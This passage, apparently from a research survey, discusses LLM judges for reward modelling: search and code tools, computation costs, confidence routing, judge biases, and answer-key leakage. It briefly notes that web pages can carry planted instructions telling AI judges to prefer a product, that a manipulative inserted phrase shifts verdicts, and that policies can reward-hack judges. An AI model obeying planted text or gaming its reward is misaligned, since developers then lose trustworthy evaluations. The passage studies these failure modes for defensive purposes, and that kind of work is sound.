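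In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (October 2026), Zhao, Hao and colleagues examined how Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant, used evidence in 256 answers that had already passed a check for correctness. Of these, 33.2% cited several web pages that all traced back to the same original source, so the agreement between pages added no independent support. Another 12.5% did not mention conflicting evidence that the assistant had found.

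The researchers turned these problems into a sequence of questions for a judge:

- Does the main claim cite a relevant document?
- Do at least two cited sources support it?
- Are those sources independent?
- Do the retrieved documents disagree, and if so, does the answer acknowledge it?
- Does the answer state the agreement without exaggeration, or attribute the disagreement to the right sources?
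- If sources conflict, does the answer weigh how authoritative and recent they are?

The judge stops at the first failure, and the position of that failure sets the grade, from 1 to 6. An answer that passes every question gets 7. On 1,160 test cases, Qwen3-4B gave the exact grade 38.3% of the time before training and 83.9% afterwards. Longer reasoning helped some models, but it was not a dependable substitute for training. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 59.6% at low reasoning effort to 50.1% at high effort.

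These scores measure how well an answer uses its sources, not whether it is true, so a careful answer based on two independent but mistaken sources can get the top grade. The judge also receives a fixed set of documents and does no searching of its own. Still, the results suggest that a search-using judge needs two separate skills, finding the right page and weighing it against others, and that small models have to be trained to weigh pages.

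### The missing test on JudgeBench

Tan and colleagues did not test any judge designed to search for evidence. No one appears to have since published a test of a strong search-using judge on the 154 knowledge pairs, even though search should help most on those pairs.

The results that come closest to answering this question are the low overall scores of Themis, which can call a search engine, and Agentic Reward Modeling, for which Xu and colleagues give no separate knowledge score. Both systems have other weaknesses, so their scores are weak evidence about how much search could help a good judge.

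The causes of GPT-4o's mistakes allow a rough estimate of how much search could help. Missing knowledge accounted for 35% of its errors in the expert review of MMLU-Pro. If it also accounted for 35% of GPT-4o's 76 failures on the knowledge pairs, and search supplied every missing fact, GPT-4o would get about 27 more pairs right, raising its score from 51% to about 68%. o3-mini reached roughly the same score by reasoning at high effort. A judge that both searched and reasoned might score higher, but the two gains would overlap where reasoning already helps a model recall a fact.

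MMLU-Pro's questions and answer key are public, so in a direct test, a judge with open web access might find the key, and its score would then measure its ability to find the benchmark online. Researchers would have to block pages that contain the questions or limit the judge to a fixed collection of reference works. They would also need to run the same model with and without search, using the same prompt, because prompting alone produced most of the gain on Apple's pairs.

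The leading models of late 2026 already judge most of the original pairs correctly without search, so those pairs may no longer be hard enough. Questions about recent events or obscure records would test search better, provided that someone checks both answers in each pair against sources and the judge's search tool doesn't simply return those sources as the answer key.

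## What do reasoning and tool calls cost?

A judge that reasons, runs code or searches uses far more computation than a scalar reward model. Providers usually charge by the token, and more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) assumes prices of $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6. At those prices, if a judge reads 1,500 tokens (the question and both answers) and writes 1,000 before its verdict, the reading costs 0.3 cents and the writing 1.2 cents.

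Reasoning usually accounts for most of the cost of inference. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports a median share of 94.7% across benchmark runs with reasoning switched on. The share is probably lower for judges, because they also have to read two answers.

Showing the pair in both orders doubles the cost of a verdict, and taking a majority vote of five multiplies it by five. Each tool call adds a delay, and the judge then has to read the tool's output.

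### Eight answers to one question

Suppose a policy writes eight answers to a question and a judge has to compare them all. A scalar reward model needs 8 scores. A pairwise judge must compare 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs, or give 56 verdicts if it sees each pair in both orders. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), RM-R1 writes about 900 tokens per verdict on RewardBench and 1,100 on RM-Bench, while a scalar model's score counts as one token. The table uses 900 tokens per verdict for all the reasoning judges.

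| Method | Scores or verdicts | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 8 | 8 |
| Reasoning judge, each answer scored separately | 8 | 7,200 |
| Reasoning judge, knockout, both orders | 14 | 12,600 |
| Reasoning judge, all pairs, one order | 28 | 25,200 |
| Reasoning judge, all pairs, both orders | 56 | 50,400 |
| The same with five votes per verdict | 280 | 252,000 |

At 1,100 tokens per verdict, the 56 verdicts total 61,600 tokens. The judge also processes each answer 14 times, compared with once for the scalar model.

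Li and colleagues measured a cost of $12.18 per 1,000 verdicts for GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. At that rate, 56 verdicts cost 68 cents, which is affordable for one hard question. But a training step with 56 verdicts on each of 128 questions would cost $87, and a thousand such steps would cost $87,000.

A knockout needs fewer verdicts than a full comparison, but it only finds a winner. That is enough for selecting an answer, but GRPO needs a reward for every answer. *Reward Reasoning Model* notes that a knockout's rounds have to run one after another. Eight answers take three rounds, while all 56 verdicts of a full comparison can run at once if there is enough hardware.

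The extra comparisons don't always lead to better choices. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tests separate scoring and comparison of all pairs on sets of four answers, measuring how much of the possible gain over a random choice each method achieves. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, separate scoring achieved 26.2% of that gain using about 199,000 tokens over 100 questions, while comparing all pairs achieved 12.3% using about 479,000. GPT-5 did better with both methods, but separate scoring still achieved more of the gain (79.8% versus 68.6%) with half the tokens. In mathematics, *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) also found that scoring each proof separately selected better proofs than a knockout or a full comparison. The scoring judge in that study had a lot of supporting context, so separate scoring may not have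 the same advantage when the judge has less.

### Waiting during training

A policy can't learn from an answer until the reward arrives. In the simplest set-up, the policy writes all its answers and training continues only after the judge has evaluated them, so the policy's hardware sits idle while the judge writes.

*Tournament-GRPO* (2026) gives the running times for training a policy to write long, open-ended answers. Judging all pairs took 28 calls per question, as in the example above, and 88.59 hours in total. A tournament that compares answers in small groups took 21 calls per question and 67.77 hours, and the resulting policy scored 6 points higher.

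Developers can avoid some of the wait for the judge by having it score finished answers while the policy is still writing others. This works well because a few very long answers often hold up a whole batch. In *RollPacker* (2025), computing rewards this way made training between 1.18 and 1.48 times as fast, depending on the model. *RRC* describes a similar arrangement, with eight copies of the judge on eight GPUs. These methods save time without reducing the amount of computation the judge does.

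Waiting for rewards causes another problem if the policy keeps training in the meantime, because each reward then applies to an answer that an older version of the policy wrote. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) points out that comparing all pairs makes this worse, because the last answer to finish still has to be compared with all the others. It instead compares each new answer only with the current best, median and worst, which takes at most 42 comparisons for 16 answers instead of 120.

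### Turning reasoning on and off

The Qwen3 models can judge with their "thinking" mode on or off, so comparing the two modes shows how much computation reasoning adds. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three of these models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. They used RewardBench, showing each pair of answers in both orders. They also gave the non-thinking models kinds of help that need less computation than thinking, and counted the arithmetic operations each method needed. The table shows the results for the 4B model. The last two columns are simple averages over RewardBench's four parts.

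| Method | Reasoning (%) | Safety (%) | Average accuracy (%) | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 77.1 | 84.2 | 79.1 | 1.00 |
| Combining several verdicts | 77.8 | 84.5 | 80.0 | 3.00 |
| Seven worked examples | 79.2 | 91.7 | 83.6 | 8.16 |
| Written rubric | 78.5 | 95.3 | 84.0 | 1.28 |
| Reference answer by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 90.0 | 85.3 | 1.42 |
| Thinking on | 96.1 | 87.7 | 89.7 | 1.82 |

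Thinking raised average accuracy by about 10 points at all three model sizes, for 1.8 to 2.2 times the computation. On the reasoning part, which is closest to comparisons decided by correctness, it added 19 to 21 points for 2.5 to 4.3 times the computation. In the table, only the reference answer comes close to that gain, and its computation figure probably leaves out what Claude used to write it.

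On safety, where a judge mainly has to apply a policy, rubrics beat thinking by 8 points for the 4B model and 13 points for the 1.7B model. But the 0.6B model did worse with a rubric than without one.

The computation figures often understate how much thinking slows a judge down. A model does roughly the same arithmetic for each token it reads or writes, so a judge that reads 1,000 tokens and writes 820 does about 1.82 times the work of one that only reads the 1,000. But it can read the 1,000 tokens together and has to write the 820 one at a time, so the wait grows by much more than the arithmetic does. The figures overstate the computation that seven examples add if the examples are the same for every pair, because a server can process them once and reuse the result.

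The ratios are higher when measured in tokens. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, found that Qwen3-4B used 3.4 times as many tokens with reasoning as without on a set of safety pairs, and 11.2 times as many on a set of general instructions. They also ran Qwen3 models on JudgeBench and two versions of RewardBench. Relative to the extra tokens used, reasoning improved accuracy most in mathematics and coding. It helped little in knowledge and safety, and sometimes reduced accuracy there. A developer who turns reasoning on for every pair therefore pays for many tokens that don't improve the verdict.

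### What tools add

Running code doesn't have to make a judge slower. Xu and colleagues report that code execution added no running time to TIR-Judge, which was faster than the judges they compared it with. They attribute this to favoring short outputs with few tool calls when they chose its training examples. A short program can also replace a long calculation in text, as in the letter-counting example.

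The developers didn't report the running time of a version trained without this preference for brevity, so we don't know how much of the speed comes from the tool and how much from the selection.

Apple's evaluation agent had no such training, and Findeis and colleagues say that its agent steps took most of the computation in their experiments. To save money, they ran those steps five times and reused the results with every baseline judge. If each of two answers contains ten claims, the fact-checker has to rewrite 20 claims, run up to 60 searches and assess the evidence 20 times before the system compares the answers. On the LongFact pairs, this improved little on the ArenaHard prompt without search.

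The agent first checks whether any tool would be useful, which avoids some of this work. The check takes a few short model calls, but it can't determine whether the tool will change the verdict.

### Judges that write nothing

The alternative is to use a judge that writes no reasoning. JEV, the commercial judge in Li and colleagues' audit, belongs to a new class of "decision models", which read a question with a fixed set of possible answers and return a probability for each. In the audit, JEV cost $0.044 per 1,000 verdicts, 1/277 of GPT-6 Astra's price, and its median response time was 0.15 seconds, compared with 1.89 seconds for GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 56 verdicts in the example would cost about a quarter of a cent.

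JEV and GPT-6 Astra both scored 92.5% on ordinary preference pairs from RewardBench, but on JudgeBench, JEV scored 78.6% and GPT-6 Astra 93.1%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to whether a judge can reach its verdict just by reading the text or has to work it out. On logic puzzles, where the judge has to work out the verdict, JEV scored 68.4% and GPT-6 Astra 95.9%.

In November 2026, Subramanian extended the comparison to 14 decision models, which scored between 66.6% and 84.6% on JudgeBench. The best one did about as well as GPT-5.6 without reasoning (84.4%), but GPT-5.6 with reasoning scored 93.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94.7%.

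A test with small models suggests that the lack of reasoning explains most of this gap. Kev-4B, a decision model built on Qwen3.5-4B's base model, scored 66.6%, and Qwen3.5-4B without thinking scored 65.6%. With thinking, Qwen3.5-4B scored 84.0%, but it took a median of 117 seconds per verdict on a laptop, compared with 0.70 seconds for Kev-4B.

Subramanian also found a way to pay for the reasoning only once per question. GPT-5.6 reasons about the question and writes a short reference answer, and the decision model then checks whether each candidate's final answer agrees with it. With the reference, 11 of the 14 models scored 90.3–93.4% on JudgeBench. The saving is largest when many answers share one reference. When choosing among 16 answers, GPT-5.6 with reasoning picked a correct one 91.2% of the time and cost 8.3 cents per question. Using one reference and 16 calls to JEV lowered the cost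 to half a cent per question, with a correct answer picked 90.8% of the time.

This helps in the same way that an expert's solution helped GPT-4o in Krumdick and colleagues' study, and it has the same limits. A wrong reference biases every verdict on that question. References also suit questions with a definite final answer. On RewardBench 2, where many questions have none, the reference lowered JEV's accuracy from 81.7% to 75.4%.

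A cheap judge is of little use if it can't tell which answer is correct. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, October 2026) tested CLM, an open model with 8 billion parameters that compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent texts, and picks the answer that best matches the question. It scored 47.5% on JudgeBench, no better than guessing, and only 53.5% after further training on 10,000 preference pairs. Skywork's scalar reward model of the same size scored 76.4%. CLM almost never changed its verdict when the answers swapped places, so a judge can be consistent across orders without being accurate.

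Developers are trying to make reasoning use less computation. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026), for example, compresses a judge's written analysis into a sequence of internal states that the judge doesn't have to write out as text.

### Passing doubtful pairs to a better judge

Routing combines a cheap judge with an expensive one. The cheap judge sees every pair and reports how confident it is. If its confidence reaches a threshold, its verdict stands, and otherwise the expensive judge decides. When the cheap judge costs *c*₁ per pair, the expensive one costs *c*₂, and the cheap judge passes on a share *p* of the pairs, the expected cost per pair is

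*c*₁ + *p* × *c*₂

Routing saves money as long as *p* is below 1 − *c*₁/*c*₂. Li and colleagues ran JEV in both orders, which costs about $0.09 per 1,000 pairs, and passed some pairs on to GPT-6 Astra, which costs $12.18 per 1,000. A confidence threshold of 0.9 sent 65% of the JudgeBench pairs in the test to GPT-6 Astra. The formula gives a cost of $8.01 per 1,000 pairs, or 66% of the price of using GPT-6 Astra alone, and the measured figure was 67%. Almost the whole cost depends on *p* because JEV is so cheap.

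The accuracy of the combination is

(1 − *p*) × *A*₁ + *p* × *A*₂

where *A*₁ is the cheap judge's accuracy on the pairs it keeps and *A*₂ is the expensive judge's accuracy on the rest. The cheap judge may therefore be wrong often, provided that it is unsure when it is wrong. JEV alone got 81.3% of these pairs right, but 90% of its errors were among the pairs it passed on. The combination scored 92.2%, against 93.0% for GPT-6 Astra alone.

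This is stricter than calibration, which only requires that verdicts with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. A judge that flips a coin and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't separate its correct verdicts from its errors. CLM comes close to this case. Nandakishore corrected its overconfidence with a single adjustment, after which its confidence reflected that it was mostly guessing. It then passed on 92–100% of the pairs, depending on the benchmark (98% on JudgeBench), so routing saved almost nothing.

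A judge can also be more accurate than chance but confident on too few pairs to save much. In Li and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 mini decided only 8% of the JudgeBench pairs itself, which cut the cost by less than 2%. Confident mistakes are a different problem, because those pairs are never passed to the expensive judge. On RM-Bench pairs where JEV's confidence was at least 90%, it was wrong 7.9% of the time when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one, compared with 1.5% when the right answer was more elaborate.

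Passing a pair from the cheap judge to a language model doesn't correct every error. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 Astra repeated 15 of JEV's 75 errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that routing could match the best language model on seven sets of judgments for 5.6% to 46.8% of its cost. On another set, made up of essays, the best combination sent 98.5% of the pairs to the language model.

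To set the threshold, developers need labeled pairs similar to the ones they will judge. Li and colleagues chose theirs on 96 pairs, only 32 of them from JudgeBench. With GPT-5.6 as the expensive judge, the resulting threshold of 0.7 worked on RewardBench but lowered accuracy by 4.8 points on JudgeBench. They later used 100 labeled pairs for each new source and a more cautious rule, which accepts a threshold only if a pessimistic estimate of the accuracy loss stays within two points. In a live test on pairs from PPE and the JudgeBench pairs written by Claude, the combination matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy of 90.2%. But JEV passed 74% of the pairs on to the expensive judge, so the combination saved only a quarter of the fee and barely shortened the median wait (1.87 seconds against 1.91). On Claude's pairs alone, it saved 9% and was slightly slower, since a pair that JEV passes on has to wait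 for both judges.

A router can also decide whether to use reasoning before the pair is judged. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to make this choice for Qwen3 from the question and answers. On pairs like those in the training data, Qwen3 with the router was as accurate as Qwen3 always reasoning, and it used about half the computation. When new pairs needed more reasoning than the training pairs, an ordinary router could exceed its computation budget. A version designed for such pairs stayed within the budget but lost some accuracy.

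In training, developers can use their existing scalar reward model as the low-compute judge. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, sent a reasoning judge only the pairs on which the reward model was uncertain, and this worked better than sending the same number of pairs at random. The savings will probably be smaller when a policy trains on hard questions with definite answers, because its samples then resemble JudgeBench pairs, which low-compute judges most often pass to a stronger judge.

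## What new errors do reasoning and tools introduce?

A judge with tools has to decide whether to check anything, then write a query or program, interpret the result and reason to a verdict. It can make a mistake at any step, and later steps don't always correct it.

### Too little searching and too much

OpenReward's training rewards a suitable choice of search tool only when the verdict is correct. Hu and colleagues also trained versions without this rule. One, rewarded only for its verdicts, learned to avoid searching, wrote shorter outputs and became less accurate. Another received the tool reward even when its verdict was wrong, and searched too much in both training and testing.

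The GRPO formula helps explain the excessive searching. The total reward in that version ran from −0.5 to 1.5, which implies the choice of tool added or subtracted 0.5. A wrong verdict after a suitable search would then earn 0.5, the same as a correct verdict after an unsuitable one. Suppose all five of the judge's verdicts on a pair are wrong, but two of the outputs used a suitable tool. Those two get an advantage of +1.22 and the other three −0.82, so the judge learns to search more even though searching didn't help. Under OpenReward's own rule, all five rewards are zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair.

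Tying the tool reward to a correct verdict is a tested remedy, though Hu and colleagues don't claim that it eliminates the problem.

### Programs that run but test the wrong thing

Giving an untrained judge a code interpreter can make it much worse, especially if it scores answers one at a time. The table shows Xu and colleagues' results for one-at-a-time scoring, in percent.

| Judge | IFEval | IFBench | CodeJudgeBench | JudgeBench |
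|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no tools | 57.4 | 55.9 | 54.9 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted to use tools | 34.0 | 27.1 | 45.9 | 59.4 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | 77.8 | 66.8 | 60.8 | 67.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no tools | 63.9 | 51.6 | 53.3 | 66.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to use tools | 73.5 | 53.0 | 47.9 | 66.5 |

Qwen3-8B's score fell 23 points on IFEval and 29 on IFBench, although both test whether answers follow instructions, which code should be well suited to check. When the model was given both answers together, its score fell only nine points on IFBench and rose slightly on IFEval.

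Scores this far below 50% probably mean that the judge often gave both answers the same score or gave no readable score. TIR-Judge's training counts equal scores as wrong. If the tests used the same rule, a judge that tied on a share *t* of the pairs and guessed on the rest would score (1 − *t*)/2 on average. Ties on 32% of pairs would produce the 34.0% on IFEval, and ties on about 46% would produce the 27.1% on IFBench. Ties are likely if the judge's program tests only requirements that both answers meet.

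Failed code explains little of the loss. Xu and colleagues report that the prompted Qwen3-8B had syntax errors in only about 5% of cases, format errors in 0.97%, and no runtime errors. TIR-Judge-Distill still had syntax errors in 3.65% of cases after training.

These rates don't include programs that run but test the wrong property. The program in the letter-writing example, for instance, counts only capital Os. That didn't matter there because the user wanted the whole letter in capitals. If a user asked for 40 Os in a letter with ordinary capitalization, the same program would miss almost all of them and return a wrong count without an error message.

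Reinforcement learning is a tested remedy for poor tool use in general. But a judge can still earn the full reward with a faulty test if its code runs and its verdict happens to be right. Xu and colleagues did not measure how often TIR-Judge's programs run but test the wrong property.

### Weak, outdated and planted evidence

In their survey, You and colleagues describe several ways gathering evidence can fail. The judge may check a claim that doesn't matter, find a weak source or misread a good one. If it stores its findings, it can carry the mistake into later steps or cases. In all these cases the verdict may look well supported because the judge did a search. You and colleagues recommend assessing the judge's plans and evidence as well as its verdicts, but they don't test whether this makes judges more reliable.

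OpenReward's judge could easily find outdated evidence, because its Wikipedia tool searches a copy from 2018. If one answer correctly names an athlete who set a world record in 2023 and the other names the previous holder, the search will support the outdated answer, and the judge's instructions don't mention the age of the copy. Developers could use a current index or show the judge the date of each source, but Hu and colleagues tested neither. The Tencent study, in which Qwen3-4B learned to grade how well answers used their sources, provides at least some evidence that training helps with conflicting sources.

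A judge that searches the open web can also encounter pages with planted instructions, such as a hidden sentence telling AI systems to prefer a certain product. You et al. recommend limiting what the tools may do and passing unsafe cases to a person, but these recommendations also come without test results.

### When the correct record lowers agreement

Even a correct reference can mislead a judge that gives it too much weight. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,808 synthetic business tasks that require tool calls rather than factual answers. An AI agent has to call several software functions with the right inputs and in a workable order.

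Six judges scored each sequence of tool calls on the choice of tools, their inputs, their order and how fully the sequence covered the request, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. A program scored the sequences on the same criteria by comparing each one with a correct record. Agreement is 100% minus the average gap between the judge's scores and the program's. Each judge scored the sequences twice, once with the correct record and once without it.

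Seeing the record lowered agreement by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and by 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but raised it by about 3.5 points for QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model. Verma and colleagues suggest that the two frontier judges followed the record's order too strictly and marked down other orders that would also work. That can only be part of the explanation, because the program also deducts points for every call that is out of position, so the judges must have deducted more than the program did.

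The comparison also favors judging without the record when the agent made few mistakes, because judges without the record are instructed to give full marks by default. On hard tasks attempted by SmolLM3-3B, the weakest agent, the record raised agreement by 3.6 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.6 for Gemini.

As a control, Verma and colleagues replaced the correct record with one from a different task. QwQ-32B evidently ignored the wrong record, since its agreement stayed within 0.2 points of its result with no record. On tasks of medium difficulty, Gemini's agreement was 92.1% with no record and 86.4% with either the correct or the wrong one. The more likely explanation is that having a record made Gemini stricter, whatever the record contained. Verma and colleagues take the drop as proof that Gemini anchored to the record, but if it had compared the calls closely with a record from another task,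 it would have marked most of them wrong, and its agreement should have collapsed.

The simplest remedy is to withhold the record from judges that do worse with it. More reasoning didn't help, since turning QwQ-32B's thinking mode on or off changed its agreement by at most 0.3 points. Asking for a separate score on each criterion raised agreement by 4.8 to 6.5 points for one combination of judge and agent, but lowered it slightly on hard tasks for another.

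These results are consistent with Krumdick and colleagues' finding that an expert's solution greatly helped GPT-4o. Their questions each had a definite answer, while several sequences of tool calls may work for the same task. The same difference may explain why Subramanian's reference answers helped on JudgeBench but not on RewardBench 2.

### Claimed authority, majority opinion and order

Judges can also be swayed by claims unrelated to an answer's content. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) defines authority bias as a preference for answers with citations or authoritative references, whether or not they are correct. Bandwagon bias is a preference for answers that seem to have majority support.

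*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) measured both biases in two reasoning models and three other models. The test on questions of fact used ten-option MMLU-Pro questions, with an added statement that a supposed authority supported a wrong option. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Judge | Mathematics | Chemistry | History | Psychology |
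|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −10 | −15 | +1 | −2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −27 | −31 | −18 | −12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | −3 | −13 | −17 | −12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −12 | −20 | −17 | −6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Llama 70B (reasoning) | −19 | −2 | −32 | −26 |

DeepSeek-R1 resisted false authority much better than DeepSeek-V3 in mathematics and chemistry, where judges can often work out the answer. In history and psychology, where judges more often have to recall a fact, R1 lost about as much accuracy as V3, and the distilled Llama lost far more than the ordinary Llama. Reasoning therefore seems to protect judges from false authority mainly when they can derive the answer. Reasoning also helped most in such cases on JudgeBench.

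False claims about majority opinion hurt accuracy more on matters of preference than on questions of fact. On one preference dataset, they lowered R1's accuracy from 73% to 37% and V3's from 70% to 25%. On the questions of fact, the change in R1's accuracy ranged from −10 to +5 percentage points.

Small differences in this study mean little because R1's accuracy on the chemistry questions before any manipulation was 76% in one experiment and 95% in another, and the paper doesn't explain the gap.

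Wang and colleagues also found that R1 favored the later answer in preference pairs. On the same dataset, it was right 60% of the time when the better answer came first and 85% when it came second. But V3, which isn't a reasoning model, had a larger gap (39% and 93%), so long reasoning is unlikely to be the main cause. On the chemistry questions, R1 scored about the same with the correct option first (92%) as with it last (91%).

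Inserting "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers increased the models' preference for the second. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models treat the earlier text as preliminary reasoning and the later answer as its conclusion. The phrase had a similar effect on DeepSeek-V3, and they attribute this to training data shared by the DeepSeek models.

They then tested three remedies: a warning about specific biases, an instruction to check for bias in general, and five worked examples. On chemistry questions with a false authority, these raised the five judges' average accuracy from 39% to 53%, 55% and 51%, respectively. With a false majority, the specific warning lowered the average by two points, while the general instruction raised it by eight. None of the three did much to reduce order bias on these questions. The exact gains are uncertain because the unmanipulated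 scores varied so much.

### Does reasoning cause these biases?

Switching reasoning on and off in the same model better isolates its effect. Jayarao and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B on 1,000 RewardBench examples and counted how often the model's verdict stayed the same after a misleading change. The table gives the average percentages.

| Change | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the two answers | 83.4 | 91.3 |
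| Claiming that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6 | 91.8 |
| Naming a supposed author, such as "Human Expert" | 91.2 | 93.2 |
| Adding an irrelevant sentence | 89.2 | 93.8 |
| Making the worse answer longer | 73.9 | 83.5 |

Thinking made the judge more consistent under every change, except that on a set of difficult chat questions, naming a supposed author changed slightly more verdicts with thinking on. The effect of order shrank most on RewardBench's reasoning questions, where consistency rose from 76.4% to 96.4%. For this model, reasoning reduces these biases but doesn't remove them.

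Stronger models may benefit less from explaining their verdicts. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), researchers told judges to give a verdict without any explanation. On hard pairs, weaker judges often became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest stayed stable or improved slightly.

### Long analyses that defend a mistake

Reasoning that looks careful can also lead a judge to a wrong verdict. Wang and colleagues found that R1's written reasoning on a chemistry question started with the correct answer, then abandoned it for the one with a false citation. They also describe R1 and the distilled Llama as starting with an independent assessment, then revising their criteria to match a false majority. These are selected examples, and a model's written reasoning may not show what determined its verdict.

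A judge can also make the opposite mistake and defend a wrong first answer. GPT-4o may have done this in Krumdick and colleagues' study when it graded answers against its own solutions. The tested remedy is to give the judge an expert's solution.

Persuasive reasoning in the answers can also cause errors. According to *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), weak judges often overrate incorrect answers that come with fluent reasoning. Strong judges are more selective, but well-written, misleading reasoning can still deceive them. The paper calls for judges that verify each step, but this is difficult for a judge that couldn't solve the problem itself.

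*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested a way to stop judges from adjusting their reasons to fit a verdict. The judge first writes notes on each answer, with supporting quotations. It can't change these notes afterwards and must base its scores and verdict on them alone. The study compared this method with a plain verdict and with a prompt that lists four criteria, using five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

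The judges compared two paraphrases of the same summary, one of which the researchers had made longer or more assertive without adding content. With the plain prompt, 4 to 11% of verdicts shifted toward the altered paraphrase, compared with 8 to 14% with the list of criteria and at most 2% with the locked notes. In another test, judges first saw false labels for who wrote each summary, then the true labels. They changed their verdicts 76 to 85% of the time with the plain prompt and 5 to 22% of the time with locked notes.

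The published prompt has judges give the verdict before the explanation, so the judges using the list of criteria may not have reasoned first. Their higher figures may therefore not show that structured reasoning makes judges easier to sway.

It is also unclear how well locked notes would work when exactly one answer is correct. In a test without labels, judges using them declared a tie on 82–94% of the equivalent summaries. A tie is correct for those summaries, but it would usually count as a failure on a JudgeBench pair. Tapwal and colleagues tested only summaries and no reasoning models, so locked notes still need to be tested on hard questions with a definite answer.

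### Finding the answer key online

If a judge with web access finds a benchmark's published answers, as it could with MMLU-Pro's, its score will overstate its ability. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes three levels of the problem for AI agents that do research online. At the first level, search results reveal a benchmark's name or a question's number. At the second, a page gives context about the question that narrows the search. At the third, a page contains both the question and its answer.

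A judge probably needs less help than a research agent because it only has to reject one of two answers, while the agent has to produce one. A page that rules out one answer's final figure is enough, even if it doesn't give the correct figure.

The method for detecting each level of leakage was designed for research agents, not judges. An equivalent check for a judge would record every page it opens and discard or rerun the pairs where it found benchmark material. This depends on recognizing every copy of that material, including partial copies on forums and in papers.

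A fixed collection of documents that is older than the benchmark, such as OpenReward's copy of Wikipedia, can't contain the answer key. But researchers who use one must either leave out questions about later events or accept that the judge will sometimes rely on outdated evidence.

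## Do more accurate judges produce better models?

More accurate judges have usually been better at picking the best of several answers. But when judges are used for training, their accuracy has poorly predicted how good the policy becomes, and two judges with nearly equal accuracy have produced very different policies. Most of this training evidence comes from open-ended tasks, and very little comes from questions with one correct answer.

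### Why accuracy on fixed pairs may not carry over

A benchmark tests a judge on a fixed set of answers, but when a judge selects among a policy's samples, each extra sample is another chance for the policy to produce a wrong answer that the judge accepts.

Suppose a judge accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, then picks at random among the answers it accepts. On pairs with one correct and one wrong answer, it would score 97.5%, because it has to guess only on the 5% of pairs where it accepts both. If the policy is right with probability *p* on each try, and the judge accepts a share *f* of wrong answers, the chance of picking a wrong answer from *N* samples is

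(1 − *p*)*f* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*) × [1 − ((1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))^*N*]

The first part is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and the second is the chance that the judge accepts anything. The table gives the results in percent for *f* = 5%.

| Policy's chance of a correct answer | 1 sample | 4 samples | 16 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 14.4 | 28.5 | 31.0 |
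| 1% | 5.0 | 18.1 | 52.0 | 81.6 |
| 0% | 5.0 | 18.5 | 56.0 | 96.2 |

The judge's mistakes matter little on questions the policy often gets right. But on questions the policy almost never gets right, a judge with 97.5% accuracy on pairs will usually pick a wrong answer if given enough samples. The formula assumes the judge's errors are independent, so the chance of picking a wrong answer will rise more slowly with the number of samples if the policy keeps repeating the same mistake.

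Training also causes a problem by changing the answers. Under GRPO, a wrong answer gets a large advantage if it is the only one in its group that the judge accepts. The policy then writes more answers like it, and the judge's error rate on the policy's answers rises above 5%. Getting higher scores from the judge without doing the task better is called reward hacking.

Even an accurate judge is less useful in training if it often gives equal scores. In an example from *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, six of eight answers score 0.8, so the policy can't learn which of the six is best.

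### Selecting among samples

Xu and colleagues tested whether TIR-Judge, their code-running judge, could pick correct answers from several samples. They used two years of AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and took 16 answers per problem from each of four policies. They also used BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, and IFEval. The table combines their results across policies, in percent. Both judges compared answers two at a time in a knockout, while majority voting takes the most common answer without a judge.

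| Test | One sample | Majority voting | RRM-7B | TIR-Judge-Zero 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 45.8 | 52.5 | 56.7 | 63.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 43.3 | 48.3 | 55.0 | 60.0 |
| BigCodeBench | 32.3 | 35.8 | 38.9 | 42.8 |
| IFEval | 80.5 | 82.5 | 82.3 | 87.0 |

TIR-Judge beat RRM by 3.9 to 6.7 points, with the largest gain on AIME 2024. But its whole advantage on AIME came from the two weaker policies, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-32B. Over both years, it picked 52 correct answers out of 120 from their samples, compared with 38 for RRM and 25 for majority voting. For the two stronger policies, all three methods got 96 out of 120. A strong policy's most common answer is often correct already, and on the hardest problems there may be no correct sample.

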